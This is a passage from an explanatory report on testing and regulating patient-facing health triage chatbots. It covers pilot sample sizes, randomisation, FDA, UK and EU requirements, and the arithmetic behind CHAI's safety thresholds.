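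A hospital might also settle for a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the chatbot is not much worse than the hospital's nurse line. If the chatbot and the nurse line each under-triage 5% of patients, and the hospital would accept a chatbot rate up to two percentage points higher, about 1,860 patients per arm are enough. Whether that margin is acceptable is a medical judgement. It would allow up to 20 extra under-triaged patients per 1,000, so it should be much tighter for emergencies.

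Staged release makes it easy to randomise patients. A hospital that can't give everyone access at once can draw lots for who gets it first, which gives both sides of the dispute part of what they want. But if only a fifth of the invited patients use the chatbot, the difference between the groups shrinks to a fifth of what it would be if they all did, and the trial needs about 25 times as many people to detect it. It is more efficient to randomise patients when they ask for help, sending half to the chatbot and half to a nurse.

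### What regulators and industry bodies require

No American, British or European regulator has set a minimum pilot size or a maximum failure rate for patient-facing chatbots. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group that develops voluntary guidance, recommends a failure threshold but no pilot size.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The law exempts some decision-support software, but Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption depends on a health professional being able to independently review the basis for the recommendation. A patient alone with a chatbot doesn't meet that condition, and the training organisation CITI Program describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". Even so, MedTech Dive reported in autumn 2026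 that no medical device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way.

The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, states that it is not guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect. It grades risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that software for patients may need tighter controls, because patients are less able to recognise errors.

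*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes an approach in which a developer first runs standard tests and then confirms the results in realistic use. The methods it lists include real past messages from patients, actors playing patients, and "shadow deployment", a trial run in the real workflow.

The FDA also uses the paper to raise the main questions in the dispute over release. According to the law firm WSGR, it asks how to choose sample sizes and whether to compare a device with the care patients would get without it, including no care at all. It also asks whether stronger monitoring after release could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this trade-off before but has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

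Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away and that the discussion paper doesn't settle which tools count as devices. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

In Britain, software intended to diagnose or triage patients can count as a medical device, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency expects the maker to hold clinical evidence suited to the software's purpose and risk. England's health service adds two safety standards, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a clinical safety officer, a log of hazards and a written case that the remaining risks are acceptable under criteria that the maker or organisation sets.

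The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring an acceptance rule. Providers of high-risk systems, including those for emergency patient triage, must test them against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds, but the providers choose the thresholds. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

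CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for general health advice chatbots gives numerical targets. Reviewers or automated systems should flag fewer than 0.01% of conversations as unsafe, and fewer than 1% of users should report a bad experience. The chatbot's answers should be uncertain in fewer than 5% of cases, and more than 90% of the resulting handovers should succeed.

To show with 95% confidence that the unsafe rate is below 0.01%, a hospital would need about 30,000 conversations with no flags, 75 times as many as in Hartford's pilot. CHAI's 0.01% limit also applies to flags, not confirmed failures. In the random sample from the Ash study, the AI judge wrongly flagged five of 594 conversations. At that rate of false alarms, even a chatbot that never gave an unsafe answer would be flagged 84 times as often as CHAI allows. A dangerous chatbot could also meet the limit if the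 judge rarely flagged anything.

The limits are also hard to reconcile. If the chatbot hands over the 5% of conversations in which it is unsure, and a tenth of those handovers fail, 0.5% of all conversations end without the help it was meant to arrange. That is 50 times the limit for unsafe conversations, so a hospital could meet both limits only if nearly all the failed handovers were harmless.
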